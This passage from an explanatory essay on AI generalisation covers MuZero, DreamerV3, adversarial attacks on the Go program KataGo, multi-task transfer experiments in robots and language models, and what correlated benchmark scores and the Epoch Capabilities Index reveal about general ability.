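MuZero worked without the rules only while it was planning. During training, a program that contained the rules still ran the real games, supplied the legal moves for the current position, and reported the winner. Planning without the rules is an advance for problems where nobody can write an exact simulator, but it still requires a great deal of practice with reliable scoring.

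The settings also varied more between games than AlphaZero's had. Schrittwieser and colleagues used 800 simulations per move for board games and 50 for Atari, and they changed how the program measured its errors and weighted later rewards. In Go, the learned model remained useful in searches up to 100 times longer than those used in training, but in Atari, more search stopped helping at about 100 simulations, perhaps because the model's predictions were less accurate.

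### One configuration for more than 150 tasks

DreamerV3 went furthest in keeping the settings fixed. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023; published in *Nature* in 2025), Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues ran it with a single configuration on more than 150 tasks in eight domains, including Atari games, three-dimensional mazes, simulated robots and the video game Minecraft. Like MuZero, DreamerV3 learns a model of its environment, but it uses the model differently. One network predicts what will happen, and two others learn from these predictions, one to estimate how good a situation is and the other to choose actions.

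A major obstacle to using the same settings everywhere is that rewards come in very different sizes. A game might award 1 point for a success or 10,000, and a learning step that suits one may be far too large for the other. DQN handled this crudely, by treating every gain as +1 and every loss as −1, which meant that it couldn't tell a large reward from a small one. DreamerV3 instead compresses numbers with the function

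symlog(x) = sign(x)·ln(|x| + 1).

This turns 1 into 0.69, 1,000 into 6.9 and 1,000,000 into 13.8, which keeps the values in order but makes their range manageable. Hafner and colleagues added several similar techniques and tested the effect of removing each one. They found that each was critical for some tasks and made little difference to others.

DreamerV3 outperformed PPO, a standard general-purpose algorithm, in every domain. In the mazes it did better than earlier specialised programs that had used ten times as much experience. But on an Atari test that allows only two hours of play per game, a more complex method called EfficientZero kept the record. DreamerV3's scores on that test also varied widely between games. According to *Is Sora a World Simulator?* (2024), a survey of such models, it averaged 112% of the human score but scored only 11% on Alien and 9% on Asterix.

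Minecraft provides the best evidence that the method works across different games. To obtain a diamond, a player must find or make a sequence of 12 items, which takes an experienced person about 20 minutes. Tuning the program for Minecraft would have been slow and expensive, so Hafner and colleagues used the default settings. Every copy they trained found a diamond within 100 million steps, and each used one graphics processor for nine days and no human examples. An earlier program had used recordings of human play and 720 processors for the same length of time.

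*TransDreamerV3* (2025) objects that DreamerV3 solves the diamond task only occasionally. This can be true even if DreamerV3 found diamonds during training, because a program that has found its first diamond may still fail in most later games.

### What separate training leaves untested

These experiments strongly support the first premise. A research group can apply one of these methods to a new game with little or no change and often get an excellent player.

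These results provide no evidence for the second premise, that learning one task helps with another. AlphaZero's shogi network started from random parameters, without anything the chess network had learned, so the experiment could not have detected whether chess helps with shogi. To find out, researchers would have to train one network on chess and then shogi, train another on shogi alone, and compare how quickly each learned shogi. Hafner and colleagues left training one world model across several domains to future work. They contrasted DreamerV3 with Gato, a single DeepMind model that learned many tasks from expert demonstrations.

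The researchers' own knowledge did carry over from task to task. DreamerV3 was the third version of its algorithm, and people had worked out which techniques would make it stable.

### Blind spots in superhuman Go programs

Even within one game, a program can be far stronger than any person and still fail to generalise. Wang, Gleave and colleagues demonstrated this (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022) with KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns through an AlphaZero-style loop. They trained an adversary solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it could only make legal moves.

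The first adversary trained against KataGo tricked it into ending the game early while behind on points. A simple rule about when KataGo could pass stopped this completely. Another adversary, trained against the protected version with about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo's normal version at 4,096 "visits" per move. Visits measure how much the program searches, and KataGo needs far fewer than 4,096 to be superhuman. With ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

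KataGo beats professionals, but the adversary defeats it by getting it to build a large ring of stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stays above 99% until shortly before it loses the whole group, sometimes until the move before. The adversary otherwise plays very badly and loses to human amateurs.

People can copy the trick. One member of the team, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of his online games against a top-ranked KataGo program, without a computer's help. He even won after giving it a nine-stone head start, which would normally make a professional who received it almost certain to win. A contributor to the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* cited a report that a player ranked 5 kyu, a mid-level amateur, had also succeeded. Players have also used the method against several other leading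 Go programs.

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games from positions that contained such rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of games against the repaired program at 4,096 visits. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this repair and two others:

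- **More practice on rings.** By May 2024 KataGo had had over twice as much of this training. A new adversary using larger rings still won 56% of games at 65,536 visits. Another, which tricked an earlier version into giving away two stones, won 91% at 512 visits.
- **Repeated rounds of attack and defence.** After nine rounds, the program could beat every earlier adversary. A newly trained one, which had used less than 5% as much computing power as the defender, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.
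- **A different kind of network.** KataGo's developer had suggested that its network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbouring patches, might have learned a local rule for whether stones are safe. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a design that can relate distant parts of an image directly. It lost 78% of games to a ring attack at 65,536 visits.

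The repairs did make attacks harder, and more search generally improved KataGo's defence. KataGo still outplays professionals in normal games. But the variations that defeated it look minor to people, who can learn to defend against all of them from a short explanation. KataGo had learned to handle the particular rings in its training without learning the general idea of a ring.

Because changing the network did not help, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness. A program that trains against a copy of itself faces an opponent with the same blind spot, so neither side exploits it or loses games because of it. The rules of Go are a perfect verifier, but only of games that are played. One remedy would be to train against a much wider range of attacks. Defending against any single known attack takes little computing power, but finding new attacks takes a lot. In the nine-round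 experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much as training the defender.

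## Training on many tasks and testing on new ones

To find out whether learning some tasks helps with others, researchers need a comparison that the game experiments did not make. Suppose a laboratory wants a robot to pick up knives and can run 10,000 practice attempts. It trains one copy of the robot's software entirely on boxes, and a second copy on ten kinds of object, none of them knives, with 1,000 attempts at each. It then tests both copies on knives. Both have had the same amount of practice, so if the second copy does better, the likely reason is the variety of its training.

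Two more scores make the result easier to interpret. The software's score on knives before the training shows whether the training helped or hurt. The score of a specialist that spends all 10,000 attempts on knives shows how well transfer substitutes for direct practice.

Many experiments do not hold the total number of training attempts equal. If a system gets 1,000 attempts at each object, one trained on ten objects has had ten times the practice of one trained on a single object, and any improvement could come from the variety or from the extra practice. Researchers also differ in whether they test a system on a new task immediately or let it practise first, which makes the test easier.

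### Gato, XLand and AdA

DeepMind's Gato, presented in *A Generalist Agent* (2022), was a single network of about 1.2 billion parameters trained on 604 tasks, including Atari games, image captioning, conversation and stacking blocks with a robot arm. DeepMind converted words, images, button presses and arm movements into a single kind of sequence and trained Gato to predict what came next in recordings of competent behaviour. Gato reached at least half the expert's score on more than 450 of the tasks.

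That result shows breadth, since Gato had trained on all of those tasks. To test transfer, DeepMind held back four tasks, fine-tuned Gato on a limited number of demonstrations of each, and compared it with an identical network trained only on those demonstrations. Gato's earlier training helped on three tasks but not on the fourth, the Atari game Boxing. DeepMind later applied the design to robot arms in RoboCat, which also generated some of its own training data.

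In XLand (2021), a program built three-dimensional worlds and set goals in them, such as placing one object near another. After practising about 700,000 of these games by reinforcement learning, agents could score in all but a few of the held-out games, and people could not manage those few either. The AdA agent (2023) had several attempts at each new task and a memory of the earlier ones. It worked out unfamiliar rules within minutes, about as fast as people did, with no change to its parameters. It adapted better when DeepMind enlarged the network or the pool of training tasks.

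The XLand and AdA results are impressive, but the test tasks used the same kinds of world, object and rule as the training tasks. This setup nearly meets the assumption behind the multi-task bounds that old and new tasks come from the same source.

### Robots and teams of agents

Later experiments varied the number of training tasks. Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, started from a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Each task was to pick up one object in one room of a simulated home, and the model initially succeeded about 30% of the time. They trained it further on between 1 and 144 tasks, then tested it in new rooms and on six objects it had not practised with.

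Training on a single task made the robot worse at picking up unfamiliar objects. Training on many tasks raised its success rate above the starting level by up to 58 percentage points in new rooms and up to 39 points on new objects. These gains required a "critic", a second network that estimates how likely each movement is to lead to success. When the robot only imitated its own successful attempts, much less of what it learned transferred to new situations.

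Each task came with 200 practice attempts, so the training sets ranged from 200 to 28,800 attempts. A second comparison suggests that the amount of practice was not the main cause of the gains, at least for new objects. Training on one object in 16 rooms barely raised success on unfamiliar objects above the starting level, while training on more objects, with one room each, raised success on both unfamiliar objects and unfamiliar rooms. These experiments all took place in simulation. On LIBERO, another robot benchmark whose tasks differ more from one another, Korniak and colleagues found forgetting but no gains on new tasks.

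Hidaoui, Ebead and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested more directly how the number of training tasks and the amount of data per task affect performance on new tasks. They trained models on recordings of agents working in teams in four simulated settings, including a warehouse where robots fetch shelves. The held-out tasks had different layouts or numbers of agents. Training on several tasks rather than one multiplied the held-out score by 3.2 on average, with a range of 1.3 to 5.4 across the settings. When they kept the warehouse tasks fixed and added more recordings of each, the models got better at those tasks but hardly any better at new ones.

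A ratio of 5.4 can make a small gain look large because the single-task models had very low scores. The gains also levelled off in every setting after a certain number of tasks. Hidaoui and colleagues attribute this to the limited size of their models. This is plausible, since larger models scored higher on the held-out warehouse tasks, but the remaining test tasks may also have needed something missing from all the training tasks.

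### A transfer table, cell by cell

An average score can hide which tasks help which. In *Gym-V*, Meng, Du and colleagues (2026) took a model that reads images and text, trained it on one category of visual problem at a time, then tested it on all six. They kept two kinds of problem in each category out of training, so even a model's score in the category it was trained on comes from new kinds of problem. The first row below gives the scores out of 100 before training, and the other rows give the change in points.

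| Trained on | Algorithmic | Cognition | Geometry | Graphs | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (score) | 3.6 | 31.6 | 5.3 | 1.2 | 36.7 | 7.5 |
| Algorithmic | +0.9 | +15.5 | +2.1 | +0.5 | +9.2 | +0.5 |
| Cognition | +2.2 | +16.7 | +3.2 | +0.5 | +5.8 | +4.7 |
| Geometry | −1.1 | +4.6 | +6.6 | −0.3 | +5.9 | −3.4 |
| Graphs | +0.1 | +8.7 | +2.8 | +0.1 | +8.4 | +3.5 |
| Logic | +2.3 | +11.0 | +1.9 | −0.1 | +9.0 | +3.0 |
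| Puzzles | +1.9 | +8.5 | −0.3 | +1.4 | +9.9 | +6.9 |

The algorithmic problems involve tracing a procedure through a grid. Training on them raised the model's score on new algorithmic problems by only 0.9 points, but raised its score by 15.5 points in cognition and 9.2 in logic. The cognition category covers tasks such as mental rotation. Scores also rose by 2.1 points in geometry and 0.5 each in graphs and puzzles. Training on cognition raised scores in every category, by 16.7 points in cognition, 5.8 in logic, 4.7 in puzzles, 3.2 in geometry, 2.2 in algorithmic problems and 0.5 in graphs.

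Training on geometry shows negative transfer most clearly. The model gained 6.6 points on new geometry problems, 5.9 on logic and 4.6 on cognition, but lost 3.4 on puzzles, 1.1 on algorithmic problems and 0.3 on graphs. Meng and colleagues suggest that many geometry problems can be solved by reading the answer straight off the picture, which fails on problems that need step-by-step work.

Training on graph problems, such as finding the shortest route through a network, raised scores by 8.7 points in cognition, 8.4 in logic, 3.5 in puzzles and 2.8 in geometry, but by only 0.1 in algorithmic problems and 0.1 in other graph problems. Logic training raised scores by 11.0 points in cognition, 9.0 in logic, 3.0 in puzzles, 2.3 in algorithmic problems and 1.9 in geometry, and lowered them by 0.1 in graph problems. Puzzle training raised scores by 9.9 points in logic, 8.5 in cognition, 6.9 in puzzles,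 1.9 in algorithmic problems and 1.4 in graph problems, and lowered them by 0.3 in geometry.

Training on one category improved scores on a different category in 25 of 30 pairings. In three of the six test categories, a model trained on another category beat the one trained on that category. For instance, puzzle training produced a better logic score than logic training did. But many of the differences are tiny, and the two categories that gained most from training on others, cognition and logic, improved whatever the model trained on. Such broad gains may come from something as basic as learning to give answers in the required form.

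Meng and colleagues conclude that broad training transfers and narrow training can hurt. They rank the training categories by the sum of each row's gains, which puts cognition first with 33.1, but half of that is cognition's gain on itself. If each category's gain on itself is excluded, algorithmic training leads with 27.8 and cognition drops to fifth with 16.4. That comparison puts cognition at a disadvantage, because it leaves the cognition column out of cognition's total, and models trained on other categories gained the most in that column. On the four columns that belong to neither category, cognition leads algorithmic training by 14.2 to 12.3. The table therefore doesn't show which category best prepares a model for the others. Geometry is the worst on all of these measures, so the evidence for harm from narrow training is stronger than the evidence for any particular broad curriculum.

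Transfer was less consistent between games that take many moves. Training on FrozenLake, in which a player crosses a grid while avoiding holes, raised the model's score on that game from 0.3 to 97.7 but lowered its score on the number game 2048 by 2.7 points. Training on Minesweeper raised the model's FrozenLake score to 45.3 but added only 1.0 point to its 2048 score.

### Agents that follow instructions in text

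In *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025) trained language models to do household chores in a text-based simulation. A model trained only on picking things up and putting them elsewhere succeeded at 63% of new chores of that type. A model trained on four other types of chore, such as heating and cooling objects, succeeded at 82%. The result is unusually informative because both models had the same amount of training data.

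The model with no direct practice on the specialist's task outscored the specialist. One likely reason is that the longer chores include most of the simpler one. Heating a potato, for example, already involves finding it, picking it up and putting it somewhere. Adding more task types to the training, including the specialist's own, lowered the score slightly to 76%, which suggests that differences of a few points here mean little. Broader training also helped in software repair, where training on five code projects gave a 37% success rate on one of them, against 28% for training on that project alone.

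With the total amount of training held equal, more variety does not always give better results. In a text adventure game, Wang and Ammanabrolu trained one model on houses with many rooms and another on an equal mixture of houses with many rooms and houses with many objects. They tested both in houses with many rooms and many objects. The model trained on the mixture succeeded 34% of the time, against 51% for the model trained only on houses with many rooms, even though the mixture had included both features of the test houses.

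A task can also be new because it combines familiar parts in a new way. For *CrossEnv*, Yu, Lan and colleagues (2026) built simulated online services and tasks that span several of them, such as booking a restaurant to fit a flight's arrival time. They trained language models of three sizes, then compared how the models did on pairs of services that had appeared together in training and on pairs that had not.

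| Model size (parameters) | Gain on familiar pairs (points) | Gain on new pairs (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| 4 billion | 30.0 | 24.0 |
| 8 billion | 28.0 | 16.0 |

The models kept between 57% and 80% of the gain when the pairings changed. They had been trained on every individual service, so this is evidence that they can recombine skills. Yu and colleagues say it does not establish that the models perform reliably in entirely new services.

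### Why predicting text involves many tasks

A language model needs many skills to do well at what seems like a single task, predicting the next piece of text. It needs some French to continue "The French for cheese is" and arithmetic to continue "17 + 25 =". Knowing whether a critic liked a film helps it predict the last line of the review.

During training, the model minimises the loss

−Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

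where xₜ is the next piece of text and p is the probability that the model gave it. If the model gives "42" a probability of 0.1 after "17 + 25 =", its loss there is 2.30. If it gives 0.8, the loss is 0.22. Any skill that makes the right continuation more probable therefore lowers the loss wherever the skill is useful, and all these lessons adjust the same parameters. This makes text prediction a form of multi-task training in which nobody has to list the tasks. OpenAI's researchers made this argument in 2019 for GPT-2, which could attempt translation and summarisation, though not well, without separate training in either.

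Two projects in 2021 then tested whether explicit training on many language tasks helps a model with new types of task. For FLAN, Google grouped more than 60 datasets into 12 types, such as translation and reading comprehension. It left out one type, fine-tuned a language model on the others using written instructions, and tested it on the type left out. FLAN beat GPT-3, a larger model without such fine-tuning, on 20 of 25 datasets. Training on more types of task generally improved results on the held-out ones. T0, from the BigScience research collaboration, used a similar design and matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets with about one-sixteenth as many parameters.

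The ability to follow instructions was part of what transferred. When Google left the written instructions out of the fine-tuning, the model did much worse on held-out tasks. Following instructions is a useful general skill, but learning it is different from getting better at one subject by studying another, which was the hope.

### Training on mathematics and testing elsewhere

Developers often train language models further on mathematics, where a program can check the final answer. They mainly use two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce worked solutions, often written by a stronger model. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own solutions and receives a reward when the final answer is right.

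By spring 2025, many researchers thought that reinforcement learning transferred well. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of models trained to reason, described generalisation across tasks and languages "far beyond what is possible with imitative learning alone". Soon afterwards, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) reported a controlled comparison in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* They trained two copies of a 14-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family on the same mathematics problems, one with reinforcement learning and the other with fine-tuning. On a coding test, the reinforcement-learning copy's score rose from 29.7% to 40.6%, while the fine-tuned copy's fell to 21.9%. On a test of following instructions, the reinforcement-learning copy stayed at about 70%, while the fine-tuned copy dropped from 69.2% to 42.3%.

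Later evidence supports the contrast between the methods more strongly than it supports the optimism about reinforcement learning. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used the same starting model, as well as Google's Gemma, with mathematics problems from the same collection, and tested both models on 14 benchmarks outside mathematics.

| Model | Method | Benchmarks improved | Benchmarks worsened |
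|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Reinforcement learning | 8 | 6 |
| Qwen | Supervised fine-tuning | 4 | 10 |
| Gemma | Reinforcement learning | 4 | 10 |
| Gemma | Supervised fine-tuning | 0 | 14 |

This time, reinforcement learning lowered Qwen's instruction-following score from 66.2% to 59.6%. The same training data also moved the two models' scores in opposite directions on several tests. Fine-tuning damaged more skills than reinforcement learning did, but it improved Qwen's mathematics far more. Qwen's score on a 2024 competition rose from 14.3% to 63.0% with fine-tuning, and to 33.1% with reinforcement learning. A developer who wants a model only for mathematics might reasonably accept the losses in other skills.

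Some of these changes probably reflect the format of the models' answers more than their ability. Both fine-tuned models scored exactly 0 on two of the tests, which would be odd if they had only become worse at the subject but is easy to explain if they no longer answered in the expected format. Format may also explain some of the gains. Qwen's score on a reading comprehension test rose from 11.8% to 53.6% after mathematics training, which seems unlikely to have improved its reading that much.

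Cheng, Huang and colleagues also offer a mathematical account of why one method can both help and hurt. In their model, a system first chooses a strategy and then carries it out. Suppose that on a new question it works symbolically with probability 0.5, checks every case with probability 0.3 and eliminates unlikely answers with probability 0.2, and that it always carries out its chosen strategy perfectly. If the training problems support the first two strategies equally, then reinforcement learning, taken to its limit, keeps their relative odds and removes the third. The probabilities become

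0.5/0.8 = 0.625, 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 and 0.

The success rate rises from 0.3 to 0.375 if checking every case is the only strategy that works on the new question, and falls from 0.2 to zero if elimination is the only one that works. Supervised fine-tuning keeps only the strategies in the worked solutions, so the model would fail in both cases if those solutions were all symbolic.

Some evidence supports this account. On 240 questions, the average number of distinct approaches Qwen used per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after reinforcement learning. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used an approach that had not appeared in 16 attempts by the original model. The original model may have used those approaches too rarely for them to appear in that sample, or training may have taught it something beyond a simple reshuffling.

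Other studies disagree about which other subjects benefit from training on mathematics. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) reports reliable gains on new mathematics problems, very small gains in coding and science, and losses on logic puzzles in larger models. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports that mathematics training improved results on puzzles but often lowered coding scores. It also reports that training on code improved results in most other subjects for a model that had already learned to follow instructions. For a model that had not, the rigid format of the code data sometimes harmed its answers in other subjects.

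Part of the explanation may be what each model learned before the experiment. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter model on 5,000 problems each from mathematics, science, logic and puzzles. The logic problems concerned knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Training on these raised the mathematics score by 24.2 points, almost as much as the 25.7 points from training on mathematics. Mathematics training raised the logic score only from 21% to 30%, while logic training raised it to 98%.

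Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, found a similar split across six subjects. Mathematics, coding and science improved with training on other subjects, while logic, reading tables and predicting what a program does needed direct training. Both teams suspect that the first group improves easily because the original training text contained so much material on those subjects. Training on all six subjects matched or beat training on one, but it used six times as much data, so the result does not show that variety is better when the amount of data is the same.

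### How new the "unseen" tasks are

The split between subjects supports the serious objection to this line of research that "unseen" tasks may closely resemble something in the training data. This is especially hard to avoid with language models, because a test question can be absent from the 5,000 problems in an experiment and still have many close matches in the web text the model was first trained on. Cheng, Hao and colleagues point to earlier work in which rewards given at random, or even for wrong answers, improved some models' mathematics. If such rewards can raise scores, a higher mathematics score after logic training is poor evidence that the model applied logic to mathematics. The training may only have made existing mathematical ability easier to use.

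Researchers can partly answer the objection by measuring how closely the test tasks resemble the training tasks. Yu and colleagues took tasks from other teams' benchmarks and grouped them by how similar their instructions were to those of the training tasks. Their models improved on average even in the least similar group, and greater similarity did not consistently bring larger gains, so near-copying probably does not explain the gains. But instructions can differ in wording and still require the same steps, so this measure may not capture the similarity that matters most.

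Simulated tasks allow better control, because researchers know exactly which rooms and objects a robot practised with. Even in simulation, though, a knife the robot has never handled is new in a weaker sense than a new profession would be. In Chollet's terms, most of these experiments demonstrate broad generalisation, and none comes near extreme generalisation. The objection therefore limits what the results show, but they still have value because help with related new tasks is useful.

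### What makes transfer succeed or fail

Similarity between tasks is the most dependable predictor of transfer, provided the tasks are similar in what a system must do. In the robot experiments, practice with a spatula helped with knives more than practice with boxes did, apparently because spatulas and knives need the same grasp. Training may not transfer between tasks that are only superficially alike. The household chores and the adventure game in Wang and Ammanabrolu's experiments both involve moving around a house by typing commands, yet a model that had first imitated solutions from one quickly collapsed when it began reinforcement learning on the other.

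Training on more varied tasks seems to help largely by making it more likely that some of them resemble the new task. One of Korniak and colleagues' methods improved from 24% to 44% success on wine bottles when the training set grew to include soap dispensers and salt shakers, which have a similar shape. If so, the number of tasks matters less than whether they add kinds that were missing. Narrowing the selection within one subject can weaken performance in another. When Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained a model only on harder mathematics problems, it scored 21.7% on a mathematics competition, compared with 15.8% after training on the full range, but its score on a basic coding test was 73.1% rather than 82.3%.

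Model size often helps, because a larger network has more room for different skills. Google found that FLAN's training improved its largest models on held-out tasks but made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at them, possibly because the training tasks used up their capacity. In Hidaoui and colleagues' warehouse, performance on the training tasks declined as the number of tasks grew, but models with up to 13 million parameters did better than tiny ones on both old and new tasks. But Yu and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model gained less on new pairs of services than their 4-billion-parameter one.

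Forgetting can cancel these benefits, and how much a model forgets depends on the order of training. Yang and colleagues' model scored 38% in science after training on science alone. Further training in mathematics cut this to 25%, but training in mathematics first and science second gave 41%. With three subjects, the model scored 64% in logic after training in the worst order and 95% after training on the same subjects mixed together. Mixing is the simplest protection against forgetting because training continues on every subject, though the mixed model scored slightly lower in mathematics than the model trained in the best order.

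Another protection is to leave the original system unchanged. Korniak and colleagues' gain on wine bottles came from a method that kept the robot's existing network fixed and used the critic only to choose among the movements the network proposed. The method that retrained the network did better overall, but it succeeded only 12% of the time on wine bottles, well below the robot's original success rate.

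## What scores across many benchmarks show about general ability

The controlled transfer experiments mostly used small models and a few subjects at a time. For the largest commercial models, most public evidence about general ability comes from benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks scored by a fixed method. The clearest pattern in the results is that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others.

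### A common factor

The psychologist Charles Spearman observed the same pattern in people in 1904, and proposed that a single "general intelligence" lay behind it. To measure the strength of the pattern, researchers look for the one weighted total of the scores that best captures the differences between test-takers, called the first principal component. If p tests all correlate with one another at r, this component accounts for a share

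(1 + (p − 1)·r)/p

of the variation. With five tests, the share is 20% if the tests are unrelated and 60% if r = 0.5.

A single general factor typically explains 40–60% of the variation in people's test scores, according to Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026). The share is higher for language models. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) found about 66% across 591 models and 12 benchmarks, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found 75% across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. Krakauer found 90%, but from only 19 models and five benchmarks.

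A single factor does not always explain the variation in models' scores. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell and colleagues (2023) studied 29 models and needed three factors, for reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes that the average correlation between Burnell's tests was 0.56, compared with 0.73 in the larger study. Ilić and Gignac suspected that the similarity of their benchmarks had inflated the general factor. They declined to call it artificial general intelligence, which they thought would have to extend to spatial as well as verbal tests.

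Test scores can have a common factor without a single common ability behind them, as the psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916. Suppose there are 100 small, independent skills and each test draws on a random 50 of them. Two tests then share about 25 skills, which gives a correlation of 25/50 = 0.5, and the first principal component of five such tests explains about 60% of the variance. Training for one test would help with the others through the skills they share, but it wouldn't help with a task that used none of the skills trained.

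Krakauer also argues that the factor has weakened as models have specialised. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards. This drop is very weak evidence, because with four models and four tests, even random scores would typically produce a first component that explains more than half of the variation. Krakauer acknowledges that the sample is too small to confirm the change.

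### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Once the best models score close to 100% on a benchmark, it can no longer tell them apart. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gets round this by combining many benchmarks into a capability index, a single score for each model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, which resembles the way examiners compare pupils who sat different papers. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

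σ(α·(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. The function σ is S-shaped, rising from near 0 to near 1, and equals 0.5 when capability matches difficulty. A steep slope means scores rise from low to high over a narrow range of capability.

Here is an invented example with two models and two benchmarks.

| | Easy benchmark (D = 136, α = 0.2) | Hard benchmark (D = 157, α = 0.1) |
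|---|---|---|
| Model A (C = 152) | 96% | 38% |
| Model B (C = 162) | 99% | 62% |

For model A on the hard benchmark, α·(C − D) = 0.1 × (152 − 157) = −0.5, and σ(−0.5) ≈ 0.38. The same ten-point gap between the models produces a score difference of 3 percentage points on the easy benchmark and 24 on the hard one.

Epoch AI estimates every model's capability C and every benchmark's difficulty D and slope α together, from the percentage scores alone. This lets it compare models that never took the same test. If model A had taken only the easy benchmark and model B only the hard one, Epoch AI could still calculate C = D + ln(s/(1 − s))/α for each, where s is the score, and get about 152 for A and 162 for B. It would need enough other models with scores on both benchmarks to estimate the difficulties and slopes.

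Real scores vary in a similar way. In Epoch AI's figures, one setting of GPT-5 mini, with an index of 142, scored 78% on mock mathematics competition papers and 19% on FrontierMath, which has much harder problems.

Ho and colleagues fitted the original statistical model to 179 language models and 38 benchmarks. The current version, Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks, and Epoch AI corrects the scores for lucky guesses and known faulty questions. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. When the index launched, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of the length of task that models could complete, as measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

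Ho and colleagues' formula represents each model's ability with a single number. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it accounted for an average of 81% of the variation in scores.

### A faster trend since 2024

Epoch AI analysed models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and found that the highest score on the index rose by about 8.3 points a year until April 2024 and 15.5 points a year after that. The size and date of this speed-up are uncertain because only 17 models set records over those four years. The 90% range is 1.3 to 3.1 times for the size and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date.

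The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models. These models write out their reasoning at length before they answer, and developers train them heavily with reinforcement learning. In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), separate straight lines for reasoning models and earlier models predicted later scores better than a single line did. Three of four measures of progress had accelerated. The exception was WeirdML, a set of unusual programming tasks that allows five attempts and no outside tools, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

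Those three measures focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where programs can check answers and where developers have concentrated their reinforcement learning. The acceleration may therefore be smaller in work that is harder to check. It also does not necessarily mean that AI has sped up its own development, since a new training method devised by people could produce the same acceleration.

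By September 2026, Epoch AI put the trend at 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for earlier models. Extending the trend gave a score of about 168 for early November, with a 90% range of 164 to 174. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored 174. The previous record was 169, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.2's score is at the top of the expected range, which may indicate a further acceleration, but one model is too few to establish it. Later that autumn, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra held the top two places.

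Differences of two or three points deserve caution, because the scores change as Epoch AI adds results. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in an earlier version of the index. Anthropic keeps an internal version of the index to track its own pace.

### Whether correlation implies transfer

The common factor in scores across benchmarks is little evidence that learning one skill improves the others, because the scores would look much the same without such transfer.

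AI developers with more computing power tend to produce models that do better at everything, so scores on different tests can rise together even if skill at one does not help with another. Similarly, a school with more money may get better results in both French and swimming, although learning French does not help pupils swim. Within three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with a single recipe, Ho and colleagues found that capability rose roughly in line with the logarithm of training computation. On average, ten times the computation added about 0.4 units on their original scale, where GPT-4o and GPT-5 are 0.9 apart. Comparing models of different ages also makes scores rise together, because early models do badly on most tests and late ones do well on most.

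This explanation is compatible with transfer. A developer might spend the extra money on training that improves many skills at once or on separate training for each skill, and the correlation would be high either way.

Developers know which benchmarks customers and journalists watch. If a company trains a model on mathematics, programming and science, all three scores go up even if learning one subject doesn't help with the others. Epoch AI warns that training for benchmarks can inflate the index, and sees some evidence that developers of models with downloadable weights do it more aggressively.

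Test questions and answers can leak into the text that a model trains on. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a benchmark's problems without having memorised the answers, and has memorised the answers to a random fifth of all the problems. It will score 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 68%. A larger model that memorises more will gain more on every leaked test, which strengthens the common factor.

Fresh tests are the best check on leakage. Slay the Spire, a strategy card game, has been around for nearly a decade, and models have read a great deal about it, so researchers at Epoch AI also tested them on its 2026 sequel (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). GPT-6 Astra won 17% of games at the original's hardest setting and 35% at the sequel's hardest setting, which is easier. Prior knowledge of the original is unlikely to explain all of the model's success at the sequel, though the two games have much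 in common. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the company similarly added two new tests of hacking ability because the model might have seen the software flaws used in the older tests during training.

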